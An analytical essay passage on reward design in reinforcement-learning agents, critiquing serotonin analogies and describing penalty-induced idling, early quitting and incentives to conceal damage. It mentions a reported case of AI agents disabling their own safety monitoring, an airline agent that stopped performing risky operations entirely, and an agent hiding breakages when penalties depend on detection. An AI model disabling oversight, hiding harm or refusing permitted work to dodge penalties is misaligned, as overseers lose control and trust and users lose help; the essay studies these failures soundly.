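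Xing and colleagues mention that serotonin may play a role in harm aversion, but their serotonin setting only makes the robot more optimistic about finding the waypoint. In the first park, patience happened to keep the robot on its route, while impatience sent it on shortcuts, which can cross rough ground that might damage it. If a waypoint had been at the edge of a pond, the high setting would have kept the robot near the water for longer. This risk is hypothetical because the trials did not test the setting against hazards.

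They also imagine a robot that keeps exploring until its battery runs out, and suggest that losing patience would save it. Language-model agents may have a similar fault. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two agents weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that "benign" over-persistence could explain this, but it had no satisfying explanation yet.

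### Penalties that make agents idle

Another mistake is to assume that an agent that avoids punishment will also avoid harming others. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model to complete tasks by typing commands into a real computer system, where it could delete files or whole databases. When its reward depended only on finishing the task, and so ignored any damage, it took an average of 3.71 harmful actions per attempt.

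Adding a penalty for each harmful command cut this to 0.66. The agent's productive commands rose from about 4 to about 13 per attempt, so the penalty did not make it passive. It completed about 10 percent of tasks with the penalty and 12 percent without it, which is well within the variation between the five training runs. With success this rare, the experiment can't show whether the penalty would make a more capable agent complete fewer tasks.

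In another experiment, Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems, penalizing each faulty step but giving no reward for a finished proof. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because a model can avoid every penalty by attempting nothing. They call this the inaction trap.

Penalizing mistakes can teach such models to do nothing, because training compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail, with 3, 2, 1 and 0 mistakes, and the last made none because it did nothing. Without a penalty for mistakes, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing. With a penalty of 1 per mistake, the average is −1.5 and the idle attempt scores highest, so the model becomes more likely to idle. If success earns 5 points and the attempt with two mistakes succeeds, that attempt scores 3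 and is reinforced most.

Rewarding good steps as well as punishing bad ones did not reliably fix the problem. In the theorem task, it failed in two of three runs and achieved a perfect success rate in the third. Li and Shi also tried general rules, such as confirming before a risky operation, in a simulated airline's customer service. The agent soon stopped carrying out risky operations at all, which satisfied the rule but left customers without help. Rules drawn from the airline's own policy prevented this, but on average the agent did no better than one trained only on the outcome.

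Mistaken punishments may also impair learning. In a customer service task, Li and Shi let the model judge its own violations. It caught all of them, but about 6 percent of the violations it flagged were false, and an agent trained on these judgements never completed the task. An agent trained with exact rules succeeded 33 percent of the time on average. The reported spread implies that one of this second agent's three runs succeeded almost every time and the other two almost never, so the comparison is weak evidence.

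Some designers have foreseen idling and prevented it. The agent in *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) decides at each step whether to call a simulator, and it loses 1 point for each call. Without any other penalty, it could earn the best possible score, 0, by never calling the simulator and never finishing. The designers therefore added a penalty that makes every unfinished attempt score worse than any finished one. If the limit is ten calls, the worst finished attempt scores −10. An attempt that runs out of time after three calls scores −3 and loses another 8, for a total of −11.

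### Quitting early and hiding damage

Some agents can also avoid punishment by ending their task. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) reports simulations in which an agent had to control a pendulum and every reward was negative. Failing ended the attempt, and agents are commonly programmed to give whatever follows failure a value of 0. Agents programmed this way never learned the task and repeated the same failure, whichever learning algorithm they used.

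If an agent loses 1 point per step and γ is 0.9, carrying on forever is worth −10, while failing is worth 0. A penalty for failure can correct this only if it exceeds 10 points. With γ at 0.99, carrying on is worth −100, so the penalty has to exceed 100. A penalty of 50 would therefore stop an impatient agent from failing on purpose but not a patient one. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) also concludes that looking further ahead can encourage failure when ordinary rewards can be negative.

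The opposite fault occurs when rewards are positive. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of tests for programs that learn rewards or imitate demonstrations, includes a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. Many programs give the final state a value of 0, which biases them towards ending early if they have learned negative rewards and towards carrying on if they have learned positive ones. The agent looks better than it is when this bias happens to suit the task.

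*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome for the agent. If they run from −1 to 0, death is the best, and the agent will choose an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available.

Copying the opponency model could lead an agent to quit a task during a difficult stretch. The model subtracts the average reward at every step, which is harmless in the tasks it covers because they go on indefinitely. In a task the agent can end, a difficult stretch that earns 0.1 per step against an average of 0.2 would count as a loss of 0.1 per step. Quitting, with a value of 0, would then look better than continuing. This is a prediction, since the model was not used to build such an agent in the original work.

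Penalties can also give an agent a reason to hide damage. Suppose a supervisor deducts 10 points for each broken item it finds, and finds half of them. The agent expects to lose 5 points per breakage. If hiding the pieces takes effort worth 1 point and cuts the chance of discovery to 10 percent, the agent expects to lose only 2 points by hiding them. Doubling the penalty makes hiding more attractive, because it now reduces the expected loss from 10 points to 3. This incentive exists whenever a penalty depends on someone noticing the harm.

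OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* argues that an agent could also go wrong by carrying a penalty over from one setting to another. An agent that has played many racing games might learn that driving off the road loses only a few points, and treat it as a minor fault where the stakes are much higher.

### When stopping causes the harm

The theory that serotonin holds back action suggests making inaction an agent's default. That default is safe only if nothing bad happens while the agent waits. Gehring and Precup's simulated helicopter, for example, would crash if the agent stopped correcting its course.

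Inaction can also harm other people. Imagine a hospital delivery robot that stops in a doorway because it is unsure where to go, and blocks an emergency team. Suppose a KL penalty, with η at 1, pulls it toward a default of staying still 95 percent of the time. If clearing the doorway earns 2 points more than staying, the robot moves only 28 percent of the time. If the delay does not affect its feedback, it moves 5 percent of the time. A default that favored staying still more strongly would lower both figures.

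Xing and colleagues imagine a self-driving car waiting at a four-way stop while human drivers keep taking its turn. They suggest the car should gradually lose patience and assert itself. In their scheme, that would mean lowering serotonin, while a designer who equated serotonin with caution would do the opposite.

Li and Shi recommend penalizing only specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent penalized for unproductive steps can most easily avoid them by taking none. This helps prevent idling, but it also means that harm caused by *not* acting has no penalty of its own. The reward for the outcome has to account for that harm, for example by depending on whether the emergency team arrived in time.

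The frozen rat and the simulated agents that stayed on painful squares showed that a built-in reflex to withdraw has the same weakness. Falling back on the original language model when HC-RLHF finds no solution also has this weakness, because it helps only if that model is safe.

### When one theory stands in for the evidence

Designers and philosophers often learn about serotonin from summaries, which can mislead them if they give only one theory. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that sentience comes in degrees and that even simple agents carry out some of the operations that matter for an animal's welfare. Tomasik concludes that present-day agents deserve very slight moral consideration.

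We can't tell from the sign of the reward which of an agent's experiences would be bad for it. For example, an agent might balance a pole for a fixed number of steps, receiving a reward of 0 while the pole is up and −1 when it falls. If the designer adds 10 to every reward, the agent receives 10 and 9 instead and behaves exactly as before. It would be strange if this change had turned suffering into pleasure.

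One of several better dividing lines that Tomasik considers comes from the brain, where animals may have separate systems for seeking and avoiding. Tomasik illustrates this with the equation "total prediction error = dopamine - serotonin". He presents the theory tentatively, crediting the equation to Daw and colleagues, calling it a model, and writing only that serotonin "possibly" carries large negative errors.

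Tomasik's selection of evidence is less balanced. He cites findings that link serotonin to harm avoidance, but does not mention that Daw and colleagues called their fast punishment signal speculative, or that it already fitted some drug experiments badly. Stronger evidence against the theory, from recordings by Cohen and colleagues, appeared a year later. Someone who took the equation from the essay today would not learn about these problems.

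Tomasik's main conclusion would hold even if the equation were wrong, because it rests on broader similarities between agents and animals. Tomasik does not claim that MaxPain's separate learner for punishment makes it suffer more than an ordinary agent. That claim would be harder to support, because it would depend on a disputed theory of serotonin and on the idea that dividing the signal matters morally even when it leaves every choice unchanged.

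To reduce possible suffering, Tomasik proposes training agents with rewards instead of punishments, while admitting that the sign may not matter for this purpose. As Tomasik also notes, the sign does affect behaviour if the agent can end the episode. A robot that loses 1 point per step has a reason to hurry to its charging station. If it gains 1 point per step instead, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, it can collect a discounted total of 10 points by never arriving, so it will stay away unless the station is worth more than that.

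Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, give a more one-sided account. They write that serotonin "appears to promote caution", suppresses impulsive actions and helps animals learn to avoid harm. They mention studies of rodents and primates but don't name any in that passage, and by the end of it they describe serotonin as a key regulator of conservative behaviour under threat.

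Feng and Du leave out several findings that complicate this account. Many serotonin neurons respond to signs of reward, and Lottem and colleagues found that activating serotonin neurons made mice work longer for water. Feng and Du mention that serotonin makes animals more patient, but they treat this as evidence of inhibition and planning. Patience can also lead an animal to accept harm for a later gain.

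The selective account does not seem to have damaged their own algorithm. In their learning rule, connections between neurons fluctuate at random, and a global signal, δ, reports whether results have improved:

change in connection = μ × p × δ

Here p is the random fluctuation and μ is a learning rate. Suppose μ is 0.1 and a connection happens to strengthen by 0.2. If results then improve by 0.5, the rule strengthens the connection by 0.01. If they worsen by 0.5, it weakens the connection by 0.01. Feng and Du associate the positive case with dopamine and the negative one with serotonin, but the rule needs only a single number that can be positive or negative, so it would work the same way in a brain with no serotonin. An engineer relying on this account might add a "serotonin" variable to some other agent and mistakenly expect the agent to behave cautiously.

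Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, left serotonin out of their agent because the evidence about it conflicted. Their method for turning a brain chemical into a setting requires one theory of what the chemical does to learning and another of what makes its level rise or fall. The designer then finds a quantity that the agent can measure and that corresponds to the cause of those changes, and a formula that converts it into the setting. Doya's idea that serotonin sets the discount factor could have served as the first theory, but they found too little agreement about what serotonin signals to supply the second. They cited contradictory studies on whether it works with dopamine, against it or independently.

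### In defence of loose analogies

A theory can be wrong about the brain and still suggest a useful algorithm. Temporal-difference learning drew on animal experiments, but it would still train game-playing programs if dopamine neurons had turned out not to signal reward prediction errors.

Lee and colleagues take this approach with the other chemicals in Doya's scheme. They call the scheme possibly too simple, but they use its links between acetylcholine and the learning rate, and between noradrenaline and the randomness of choices. Their agent measures two kinds of uncertainty. E is its own ignorance, which shrinks as it learns, and A is the randomness of the outcomes, which does not. The settings are:

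learning rate = E / (E + A)

consistency of choice = 1 / (average E over the actions)

Suppose A is 1 and E starts at 4 for every action. The learning rate is then 0.8. The consistency is 0.25, so the agent picks an action that seems 1 point better than the alternative only 56 percent of the time. Once E has fallen to 0.25, the learning rate is 0.2 and the consistency is 4, so the agent picks the action that seems better 98 percent of the time. If the world changes and E rises again, the agent goes back to learning fast and exploring.

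Lee and colleagues tested the agent on a gambling task with several options, whose payouts changed occasionally without warning. They compared it with two standard methods, one that favours uncertain options and one that chooses with a fixed degree of randomness. They report that adapting the settings helped, though the results varied a lot.

Lee and colleagues also reversed one of Doya's links. Doya had connected noradrenaline with less random choices, based on its short bursts, but they looked at its steady background level and connected it with more random choices. The biology could have justified either design, so the evidence for their agent has to come from its performance in the task, and good performance would not show that they are right about noradrenaline.

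This defence applies only to what an algorithm's tests have measured. Xing and colleagues' trials support the claim that their serotonin setting changes how long a robot searches, but not that it makes the robot safer. To test safety, they could place hazards near some of the waypoints, count accidents at both serotonin levels, and compare the results with those of a robot that uses a plain timer.
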